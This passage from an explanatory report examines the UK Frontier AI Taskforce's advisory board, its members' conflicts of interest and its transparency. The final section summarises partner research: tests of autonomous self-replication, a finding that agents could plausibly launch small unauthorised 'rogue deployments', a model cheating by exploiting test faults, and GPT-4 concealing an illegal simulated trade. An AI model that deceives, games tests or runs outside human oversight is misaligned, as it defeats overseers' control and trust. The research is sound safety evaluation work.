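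Chowdhury came to do research and development, however, and there is no sign that she sat on the board. Hogarth wrote that she would help with "safety infrastructure" and with evaluating AI's effects on society. In the same report, he described her as the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which she co-founded, so she may not have been working for the Taskforce full time. She also arrived too late to have much influence on what the Taskforce showed about societal harm at the summit, which began two days later. Her appointment shows that the Taskforce took social harms seriously enough to hire a well-known specialist, but it did not give anyone outside government a say in how much weight those harms would receive.

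The government also consulted more widely than the board's membership suggests. The reviewers of its discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), included Bengio and Paul Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman, who has studied AI's social impact. They only commented on a draft, and the paper did not claim to represent their views.

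Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI and data affect people and society, told the Communications and Digital Committee that organisations representing affected groups are often the first to understand how AI affects those groups. He urged the government to give these organisations a voice in its policy-making and its new institutions. He was speaking generally and did not criticise the Taskforce's advisers, but his argument applies to its board, which had no member from such an organisation. Katherine Holden of techUK thought the Taskforce could help to establish which risks from language models were really new, but would need more resources to work on this with civil society and industry.

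Much of that wider conversation took place elsewhere, including at the AI Fringe, a series of events in October and November 2023 that set out to broaden the discussion beyond frontier safety. The organisers kept the series separate from the official summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Faculty both helped to edit a report on the events.

### Later verdicts

On 9 November, ministers described a broader remit, telling the UK Parliament that the new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2024, a Lords committee still concluded that the government's approach to AI had become too focused on a narrow view of safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). This supported Harding's argument only in part, because the peers wanted more attention to near-term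 security risks and economic opportunities as well as near-term harms to society. Stowell warned against missing those opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted in Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*.

Hall's criticism grew sharper in UKTN's *AI policymaking captured by ‘tech bro takeover’, Professor Dame Wendy Hall warns* (2024), where she complained of a "monoculture" at the top of AI policy since the AI Council closed. UKTN counted nine women among the Council's 19 members, whereas the new institute's chair, director and three research directors were all men. The comparison left out Jade Leung, who had become the institute's chief technology officer that May. The Taskforce's original board had two women among its seven members, but a more even balance would not by itself have added an ethicist or a civil society representative.

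By April 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hall was calling the institute the best of its kind in the world. She had already thought its security work was good from the beginning. Lawrence, who appeared beside her, was still unhappy about whom the government listened to. He said people with "supply-side interests", such as those who could provide infrastructure for AI, dominated the advice reaching DSIT, and that ministers should pay more attention to the problems of ordinary citizens and small businesses.

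## The objection about funders, employers and conflicts of interest

Other critics thought the advisers and partners were too closely tied to one another, to a few funders and to the companies whose models the Taskforce would test. Politico published an early version of this criticism on 14 September 2023, in an article headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The House of Lords committee later cited the article when reporting the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms.

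The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates democracy, data and disinformation, made a more detailed case on 30 October in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. In a longer dossier, it called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest", but it examined only three of the seven board members (Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford and Yoshua Bengio), one staff researcher (David Krueger) and one partner (ARC). It reported nothing against the security officials or Helen Stokes-Lampard.

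The Citizens blamed the influence of the technology industry and of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The part of EA relevant here gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Byline Times described the movement as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money, but this is only one of its ideas.

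These two influences may conflict, since a company would like lenient testers and a funder who fears catastrophe would like strict ones. The Citizens argued that they are compatible because big companies benefit from talk of a distant apocalypse, which draws attention away from the harm they do now and may lead to rules that keep out smaller competitors. This theory about motives could be true, but the financial links that The Citizens found do not establish it.

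### Paul Christiano's overlapping roles

The case is strongest against Christiano. The Taskforce named him as an adviser and ARC Evals as a partner on the same day. ARC Evals was a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, and became an independent organisation called METR that December. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he was also a board member and technical adviser there but no longer has any connection with it.

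So the government was taking advice from the founder of an organisation that it also relied on for tests. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce described Christiano as a co-founder of ARC but did not say that ARC Evals was part of ARC, or whether he would stay out of discussions about its work. He could have recommended more work for his colleagues or been slow to criticise their methods. There is no public evidence that he did either, and his opportunity to do so depended on how much influence the board had.

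Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The Citizens asked DSIT whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer. The question was fair, because an adviser who owned shares would gain if tests went well for the company, but nobody has shown that Christiano owned any.

The Citizens also looked at a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with EA, made to OpenAI in 2017. Christiano was then working at OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters and sharing a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens linked to Open Philanthropy's disclosure of these relationships. The relationships show how small the social circle was, but the grant was made six years before the Taskforce chose its board. Byline Times reported that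 Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that took $5 million from the fund of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but this has even less bearing on his advice to the UK.

The Citizens did not mention Christiano's tie to Anthropic, which was probably the most serious. In September 2023, Anthropic named him as one of the first five trustees of a body that would help to govern the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and it was due to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic was one of the three companies that had promised the Taskforce access to their models.

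Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested", and the arrangement was meant to protect the public as well as the stockholders. Christiano therefore had no obvious reason to want a high share price, but his two roles could still have conflicted. If the Taskforce had found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models, he might have been advising the government on what to do about the company while helping to choose the people who ran it. He could also have learned confidential information in either role that was useful in the other.

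Jason Matheny, another of the five trustees, was the chief executive of RAND, a Taskforce partner. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong. Christiano stayed until April 2024, when he took a job in the US government. If RAND's policy work was a good enough reason for Matheny to leave, Christiano had at least as good a reason, because he was on the advisory board of a body set up to test Anthropic's models.

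### Open Philanthropy's grants to partners

The public record confirms that Open Philanthropy supported several of the partners. These are its grants to ARC and the Center for AI Safety:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | March 2022 | $265,000 |
| ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | After November 2022 | $4,025,729 |
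| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 ("exit grant") |

ARC received about $1.5 million in total, based on amounts listed by Open Philanthropy and dates in Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The Center for AI Safety received about $11 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists the first and last of the center's grants, and Open Philanthropy described the other as a continuation of the first. Open Philanthropy had also funded Redwood Research and RAND, so at least four of the eleven partners had taken its money or belonged to an organisation that had.

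An organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to stick to subjects its funder cares about, and may hesitate to tell a government that the funder's main worry is exaggerated. But both ARC grants and the two larger grants to the Center for AI Safety were for general support, which normally leaves the recipient free to decide how to spend the money. An exit grant is usually the last a funder makes as it ends regular support. If that was true of the Center for AI Safety's exit grant, the organisation had less reason to please Open Philanthropy by the time of the summit.

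The grants do not show that Open Philanthropy told anyone what to say to the Taskforce, since a funder can choose organisations that already agree with it. This is a good answer to the charge of control, but a funder can also influence a government without giving instructions. If one funder's judgement helps decide which researchers can make a career in a field, a government that recruits from that field takes on some of that judgement too.

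The Lords committee raised a similar problem in its February 2024 report, which warned of "groupthink" and of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve private interests. It thought capture could happen without lobbying if officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a narrow pool of private sector experts. The committee was writing about AI policy in general and did not single out Open Philanthropy, but its account fits the Taskforce's position in 2023 better than The Citizens' account of experts who serve hidden interests.

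### Ties to Google, xAI and Faculty

The Citizens complained that Google had given money to Mila, Bengio's research institute. It listed $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022, and linked to Mila's announcement of the second donation. An adviser who needed Google's next donation might have been tempted to judge its DeepMind models leniently.

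That inference is not very convincing. The money went to Mila, a large research institute, rather than to Bengio, and The Citizens did not say how much of Mila's budget it covered. Bengio had also criticised the industry's spending priorities when he welcomed the Taskforce, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to please a corporate donor.

His link to ServiceNow, an American software company, is an even weaker reason for concern. In 2020 ServiceNow bought Element AI, which he had co-founded, and he stayed on as a research adviser. The Citizens pointed out that ServiceNow sells to British public bodies and asked whether this had played any part in his selection, but had no evidence that it had.

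According to The Citizens, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and were among the investors when it raised £130 million in 2022. The group's description of Clifford as "deep in Google money" goes too far, because the two men invested as individuals. Their investments gave him no stake in DeepMind's success, but a founder may not want to annoy investors he could need again. Clifford was on sabbatical from the company, but he was preparing a summit at which DeepMind had a great deal at stake.

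Faculty is a more direct example. The company had a Taskforce contract, and Hogarth had owned part of it. In September 2024, someone making a freedom of information request described Clifford as a Faculty shareholder too. DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) includes the request, but the department released only part of the information. If the requester was right and Clifford already held the shares in 2023, the vice-chair of the advisory board stood to gain when a partner won government work.

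The Citizens also overlooked Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He advised xAI, the company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no shares, according to later press reports. An adviser to one AI company could learn how a government planned to test its competitors, or could encourage tests that suited his own company. The danger was probably small in this case, because xAI was not among the companies that had promised the Taskforce access, and Hendrycks's organisation was meant to connect the Taskforce with other scientists rather than judge particular models.

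### The rules and what the public could see

Hogarth had promised that DSIT's conflicts of interest policy would cover all appointments, and so would the standard business appointment rules, which deal with the jobs people take after leaving public service. Byline Times asked the department what this meant in practice for the advisers and received no reply.

The business appointment rules apply only when someone's term ends, so they could not have done much about the ties that mattered most in 2023. Christiano was an adviser, the founder of a partner's parent organisation and a trustee at Anthropic at the same time. Any protection had to come from the conflicts policy, and the public could not see how DSIT applied it to him.

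DSIT was more open about Hogarth. In *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, it said he had agreed not to hold investments directly related to the Taskforce's work, to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests. He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI.

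Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT considered the company outside the Taskforce's scope. He sold all these holdings at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, had told the Lords committee in an October 2023 letter that she and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail (Munby, 2023).

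DSIT does not appear to have published a similar register for the seven advisers. According to the freedom of information request, the department said Clifford had declared all relevant conflicts to its permanent secretary (Munby held the post in 2023). That may well be true, and the advisers may all have done the same. But when a declaration is private, officials judge whether a conflict is serious and no one else can check their judgement.

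The Lords committee found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy, and it was reassured by how seriously officials took the matter. But it complained that there was no deadline for confirming that he had completed the agreed steps, and that too little information about those steps was public. It recommended that people in high-profile AI posts be required to make a public statement within six months of their appointment.

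In May 2024, the government responded that the AI Safety Institute required everyone who joined its Research Unit to declare any conflicts of interest, Computer Weekly reported. This requirement covered staff but not outside advisers or partner organisations, and the government did not promise to publish the declarations.

A House of Commons committee later wrote to the government about Clifford's appointment to what it called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which funds a good deal of AI-related research, and the committee saw "a clear conflict of interest". The letter concerned ARIA rather than the Taskforce, and his later job does not show that he favoured Anthropic in 2023.

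### Whether a small field excuses the ties

The obvious reply is that almost every expert on frontier AI had such ties. The Lords committee accepted that some conflicts were inevitable if the government wanted private sector expertise, and praised people who entered public service at a financial loss. A rule against anyone who had worked for OpenAI or taken a grant from Open Philanthropy would have excluded Christiano and ARC Evals, along with much of the relevant experience.

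The ties were also far from universal. Four of the eleven partners (Trail of Bits, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific) were businesses that sold services to clients, and the security officials on the board had made their careers in work unconnected with Open Philanthropy. If these companies and officials reached the same conclusions as ARC Evals, a shared funder would be a poor explanation.

But the shortage of experts justifies only the ties that come with expertise. Christiano was useful partly because of his years at OpenAI, but not because of his seat on Anthropic's trust. He could have given up that seat or stood aside whenever the board discussed Anthropic. DSIT could also have asked him to keep out of any decision about ARC Evals and told the public that he had agreed. Perhaps it made such an arrangement privately, but the shortage of experts was no reason to keep the terms secret.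 If conflicts were unavoidable, the public had more need to know how officials were handling them.

### Christiano's later posts

Christiano faced the same objection in the United States. In March 2024, he was expected to join the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff were threatening to resign because they feared his links to EA would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources.

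Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The government appointed Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica then looked for public signs that staff were considering leaving and found none. Staff at the agency may have been angry, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

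Christiano lists himself as a former technical lead of both the US institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2026 he returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director, while continuing to advise CAISI one day a week. ARC also still has ties to other safety groups. Its three-member board now includes Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, but this does not show that the two partners shared a director in 2023.

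On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. The committee has the final say over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the non-profit, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

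Because he still advises CAISI, the appointment came with published conditions. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, in his government role, he would withdraw from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The second condition matters because an OpenAI director might gain from a competitor's bad result. It also excludes him from much of the work CAISI wanted him to do.

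Some critics saw the appointment as part of a pattern in which AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Christiano has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is not an obvious choice for a company that wants to avoid internal criticism. His independence will be easier to judge if he and the committee ever have to decide whether to hold back a model. The conditions took one sentence to state, and DSIT could have published something similar about ARC Evals and Anthropic in 2023.

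## What the advisory board could do and what is known of its work

The complaints about the advisers' narrow expertise and outside ties matter most if the board influenced what the Taskforce did. The board had distinguished members but no formal power, and the main official documents about it do not describe any meetings or advice.

### A board without powers

The Taskforce's advisory board did not have the authority that a company's board of directors usually has to approve the budget and dismiss the chief executive. The Taskforce's first progress report set out a chain of responsibility that did not include the board. Hogarth reported to ministers, and DSIT's top official was accountable for the money. Nothing in the report suggests that Hogarth needed the board's agreement to hire someone, sign a contract or test a model.

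Hogarth described the members' purpose only in general terms, such as connecting AI research with national security. He wrote that Clifford's appointment as vice-chair showed how closely the government was coordinating the Taskforce with the summit. He did not name a chair, although he may have been chair himself. He also did not list questions for the board to consider, and did not promise to publish its advice or to explain his reasons if he rejected any of it.

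The body the board advised had little power of its own. In its November 2023 policy paper, the UK government wrote that the new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release AI models. If Bengio had thought a company's next model was too dangerous to release, he could have told Hogarth, who could have warned ministers, but the ministers would then have had to persuade the company.

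"External Advisory Board" was an odd name for a group in which only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard came from outside government. "External" may have meant outside the Taskforce, and Hogarth said openly, in a statement published by the University of Birmingham, that the first members came from "academia, industry, and government". But the name could easily have led people to expect independent scrutiny, and serving officials are poorly placed to criticise ministers in public.

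The security officials could still be very useful without a vote of the board. Keast-Butler could ask GCHQ's specialists to help the Taskforce, and Collins could bring its findings to the people who coordinated national security policy. If the board had much effect in its first months, it was probably through such help rather than through joint decisions by its seven members.

The board probably did not shape the first partnerships, because Hogarth announced its members on the same day as ARC Evals, Trail of Bits and the other early partners. Some members may have advised him informally before then, but there is no public sign that they considered the choices as a group. They had more opportunity to comment on the five partners added in October, although the Taskforce was then busy preparing for the summit.

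### What the government published about the board

The main official sources are the progress report that introduced the board, the policy paper that transferred it to the AI Safety Institute, and a May 2024 progress report in which Hogarth thanked its members. None contains terms of reference, which would normally set out an advisory body's purpose and rules. They also omit meeting dates, members' pay and the length of their appointments. DSIT may have recorded all this information in unpublished papers.

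DSIT disclosed more about the chair, Hogarth. It listed his outside interests and the start and end dates of his three successive appointments, the last of which was due to end in December 2025. The freedom of information request about Clifford concerned his declarations of interest, so even a full answer would have revealed little about the board's work.

Ministers did not mention the board in two explanations they gave Parliament about the institute. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the institute's mission and scope to Baroness Stowell's committee, but only the policy paper she attached covered the board. The following spring, Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a parliamentary question about how the institute would report its findings and recommendations. He said that it reported directly to the Technology Secretary, who would update Parliament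 "in the usual way", and that it would publish findings where it could do so without revealing commercial secrets or sensitive security information. These omissions are weak evidence that the board was unimportant, since neither minister was explaining where the institute got its advice. They do suggest that the government did not see the board as a way of holding the institute to account.

Advisory bodies of this kind can be much more open. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital services across government, has a panel that advises on the responsible use of AI in the public sector. The panel's terms of reference, in *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (GDS, 2025), are only a few pages long, but they give most of the details about the panel that are still unknown for the Taskforce's board.

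| Subject | Taskforce's board, in the three main documents | GDS panel |
|---|---|---|
| Status of advice | No rules given | Ministers may accept or reject it |
| Pay | Not given | None |
| Length of appointment | Not given | One year, with a possible extension |
| Time expected | Not given | One to two hours a month |
| Meetings | No dates or frequency given | At least one full meeting a quarter, with six outside members present |
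| Public record | None promised | Short summary of each full meeting |
| Final report | None promised | Written report to the minister after the first year |

The GDS panel has no more power than the Taskforce's board had. Its advice is not binding, and its members can give only a few hours a month. But unlike with the board, outsiders can find out what the panel is for and, if officials keep their promise, what it has discussed. Members must also follow the government's code of conduct for the boards of public bodies.

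The panel has a wider membership too. Its independent chair is Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, an organisation that works on data governance. The Government Digital Service's page *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other members, including Neil Lawrence, Gopal Ramchurn, who leads Responsible AI UK, and representatives of the Trades Union Congress and local councils. This is much closer to the range of people Baroness Harding wanted in 2023. But the panel advises on how the government uses AI, so it does not fill the gap she saw in advice about the most capable models.

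The panel was slow to start, despite its good published rules. GDS issued the terms in July 2025, but the members did not meet until 2 March 2026. After that meeting, the page carried a short account of it but no minutes. Hogarth, by contrast, had named his board within 11 weeks. A government that expects dangerous new models within months has some reason to prefer his speed, although writing down a few rules need not have taken long.

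The need for secrecy is a better defence of the Taskforce's silence. The GDS panel can review projects only up to the classification "OFFICIAL – SENSITIVE", while the Taskforce's board included the head of an intelligence agency and might have discussed methods of attack that nobody should publish. That would justify withholding parts of the board's minutes, but not its purpose, the dates of its meetings or its members' terms. The Ministry of Defence also handles secret work, yet it has a web page for the terms of reference, membership and minutes of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel it set up in 2021.

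### The board after November 2023

The UK government transferred the board in part of one sentence in the policy paper that launched the AI Safety Institute. It wrote that the board "will now advise" the institute and that Hogarth would stay as chair. Ministers did not explain whether the board's job would change, although the Taskforce had been preparing for a summit that was now ending and the institute was meant to be permanent.

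The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) contains the fullest later tribute to the board. In it, Hogarth listed the board's recruitment as the third of seven achievements from his first year, after building the testing team and appointing its research leaders. He called the board "exceptional" and said he was "incredibly grateful" for its members' support. He gave no example of that support, and the passage does not show that the board changed any test, appointment or research plan.

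Whether the board still exists is unclear. In autumn 2026, a web page of the AI Security Institute listed its director, chief strategy officer, research directors, chair and vice-chair but did not mention an advisory board. Hogarth was still chair, so the government must have extended his appointment. The board's absence from the page does not prove that it has closed. If it has, the members may simply have stopped meeting, since an informal body can end without an announcement.

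In September 2026, Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she will continue to give strategic advice on AI safety and security. Her post differs from the one Clifford held in 2023, which was vice-chair of the advisory board. The announcement did not explain how her advice would relate to the board's, if the board was still operating.

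In July 2026, the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. It also created a new AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes as a team to drive overall AI strategy and pursue growth and better public services. This is a separate body from the taskforce Hogarth led in 2023. The Cabinet Office did not mention the old advisory board in that announcement either.

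### Bengio's international scientific report

Yoshua Bengio's work on an international review of AI safety is the clearest product of any adviser's link with the UK. Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed that they needed a shared account of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the writing. Hogarth said the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically summarises climate science for governments.

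The process separates scientific writing from government oversight. Bengio chairs a group of academics who review existing research and draft the text. An international panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations oversaw the first version. The AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat that coordinated the project. The writers were to summarise evidence and identify where more research was needed, without recommending policies or laws.

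Their interim report on general-purpose AI appeared on 17 May 2024, just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. DSIT published summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, before the AI summit in France. Bengio also chaired the second full edition, published in February 2026 before a summit in India.

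DSIT's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was broader than critics of the Taskforce's board might have expected. It covered biased decisions, disruption to jobs and economic inequality as well as disinformation and fraud. It also recorded disagreements, including over how fast AI would improve and whether people might lose control of it with catastrophic results. Bengio had strong views about that danger, and it is to his credit that the report did not present them as settled science. The report's breadth weakens the suggestion that one of the board's best-known members would let governments hear about only one kind of risk, though it does not answer Harding's complaint about the board.

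The report was not the work of the Taskforce's expert advisory board. It had a different purpose, its own writers and a similarly named Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members represented governments and international bodies, while Hogarth's seven advisers were there to help one British team. There is no public evidence that the board planned or reviewed the report, or that Bengio consulted the board's other members about it.

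It is also unclear whether Bengio's place on the board led to the commission. The government chose him less than two months after announcing his appointment as an adviser, so officials would have known him and perhaps found him easy to work with. But he was one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, and the UK could well have asked him to lead the report even if the board had never existed.

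His two roles did overlap in one respect. Under the policy paper, the institute would run the report's secretariat, and its own research was expected to inform the text. Bengio was therefore advising an organisation whose staff supported his review and whose findings might appear in it, which gave him some reason to treat those findings favourably. The international panel was a sensible safeguard, because a British institute would have found it hard to steer a document that 30 countries were watching.

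### Matt Clifford's later roles

Like Bengio, Clifford later influenced AI policy more visibly through other work than through the board. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published in January 2025, concentrated on computing power, skills and the wider use of AI. He also served as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. These roles gave him direct access to the Prime Minister, which board membership did not guarantee.

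Clifford was still chairing ARIA when he accepted his job at Anthropic in 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to that arrangement in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), in which its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked what assessment officials had made before allowing it. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain an advantage from ARIA's information.

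Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September, and four days later he decided to resign from ARIA. He wrote that he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. McDonald let him stay until 6 November so that ARIA could arrange a handover, but tightened the conditions. Until then, ARIA could not make partnership agreements with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. The resignation did not fully satisfy Onwurah, who said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

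The episode shows that the public can learn a lot when a parliamentary committee asks about a particular person's duties and conflicts of interest. McDonald's letter gives more detail about how Clifford's last two months at ARIA were handled than the three main documents about the Taskforce's board give about the duties of all seven members.

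## Partners' work on autonomous and deceptive AI systems

The advisory board left almost no public record of its work, but several partner organisations publish research. ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all worked on loss of control. ARC Evals tested whether AI systems had the practical abilities to operate without human help. Apollo looked for models that deceive the people overseeing them, and Redwood studied how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure what they will do. All three had other projects and other reasons for this research, so not everything they published was work for the Taskforce.

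### ARC Evals' tests of autonomy

A system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" would have to copy itself, cope with obstacles, and acquire resources such as money and computing power. A company can normally switch off an AI model because it controls the computers the model runs on, but that would not be enough if the model could pay for computers elsewhere and run copies of itself on them. METR, formerly ARC Evals, argued on its old home page that if AI systems with harmful aims could do this, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage. It also thought that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that carried a significant risk of global catastrophe.

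The testers gave a model a goal and watched how far it got. This measured the model's ability, but could not show whether it would ever pursue such a goal without being told to.

ARC Evals first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It published a note about the tests on 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research*. Beth Barnes, who led the project, said it was working with the companies as a third-party evaluator. She did not think the systems of the day were capable enough to pose very large risks to the world, but warned that this could change quickly.

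A fuller report on language-model agents followed on 1 August, the date given in LessWrong's *METR (org)*. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. The program sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action it could take. The model chose an action, the program carried it out and returned the result, and the model chose again. A person watched throughout and could step in.

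ARC Evals built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

The pilot study's results were more useful as a warning than as reassurance. An agent may fail because the model lacks an ability or because the testers gave it poor tools. ARC Evals expected that further training could produce much better agents from the same models, and warned that its tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

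### What models could do by 2026

That caution was justified, and the failures of 2023 no longer show what AI agents can do. The AI Security Institute has 20 tests of its own for the skills a system would need to copy itself. On 11 of them, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to keep their access to the computers. The tests were simplified, so success did not mean that a model could do the same on the open internet.

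Agents also became much better at ordinary software work. In the institute's tests in late 2023, the best models almost never completed tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more. By mid-2025, they did so over 40% of the time.

METR now summarises progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) estimated in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests, and METR counted those attempts as failures. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks could measure reliably. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It has since evaluated newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

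METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contains the finding closest to ARC Evals' original concern. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

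In 2023, ARC Evals was studying agents that could complete only simple tasks. METR now has to estimate how large an unauthorised operation by AI agents would have to be before a company could stop it. The tests have changed too much since 2023 to measure exactly how much agents have improved.

### What ARC Evals did for the Taskforce

None of the 2023 tests described above appears to have been done for the Taskforce. ARC Evals published its note on GPT-4 and Claude more than five weeks before ministers announced the Taskforce. The August report came out after Hogarth started work but before he named ARC Evals as a partner, and there is no sign that he asked for it. These studies explain why the Taskforce wanted ARC Evals, but they do not show what the partnership produced.

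The Taskforce announced that ARC Evals would assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. This could have meant testing unreleased models or estimating what the models expected in 2024 would be able to do. The Taskforce published no assessment under ARC Evals' name, and its second progress report did not describe any results from the work.

The terms of the partnership are also unclear. In the October 2023 notice that Dean reproduced, the government announced contracts with three other partners but said only that it was "working with" ARC Evals. The difference may have been stylistic, but there is no public evidence that the Taskforce paid ARC Evals for a particular piece of work.

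ARC Evals announced on 19 September that it would separate from the Alignment Research Center, according to METR's *Updates*. A week later, it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company plans stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. *Updates* has no entry about work for the Taskforce, but this is weak evidence that little happened, because an assessment of unreleased models could well have been confidential.

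The group completed the separation on 4 December and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR lists the government's AI Security Institute as a current partner and a funder, but does not give the amount or describe a joint project. The institute has used METR's time-horizon method to measure progress on cybersecurity tasks. It also adopted METR's standard format for writing tests of AI agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR releases standard for portable AI agent evaluation tasks*, an AI-written summary of METR's announcement. The shared format was of practical help because it lets one organisation run another's tests without rebuilding them. But METR developed these tools for the whole field, and the institute could have used them even if the Taskforce had never named ARC Evals as a partner.

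METR's later work also bears on whether outside testers can be neutral. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they give it extensive free access to their models. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. The warning supports Hogarth's view that governments need their own testers, although the Taskforce also relied on the companies for access.

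### Apollo's stock-trading study

Apollo produced the clearest example of a partner's research appearing in the Taskforce's work. On 1 November 2023, members of the Taskforce showed the Bletchley summit a study in which GPT-4 made an illegal trade in a simulation and then concealed the reason. Apollo had carried out the study, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

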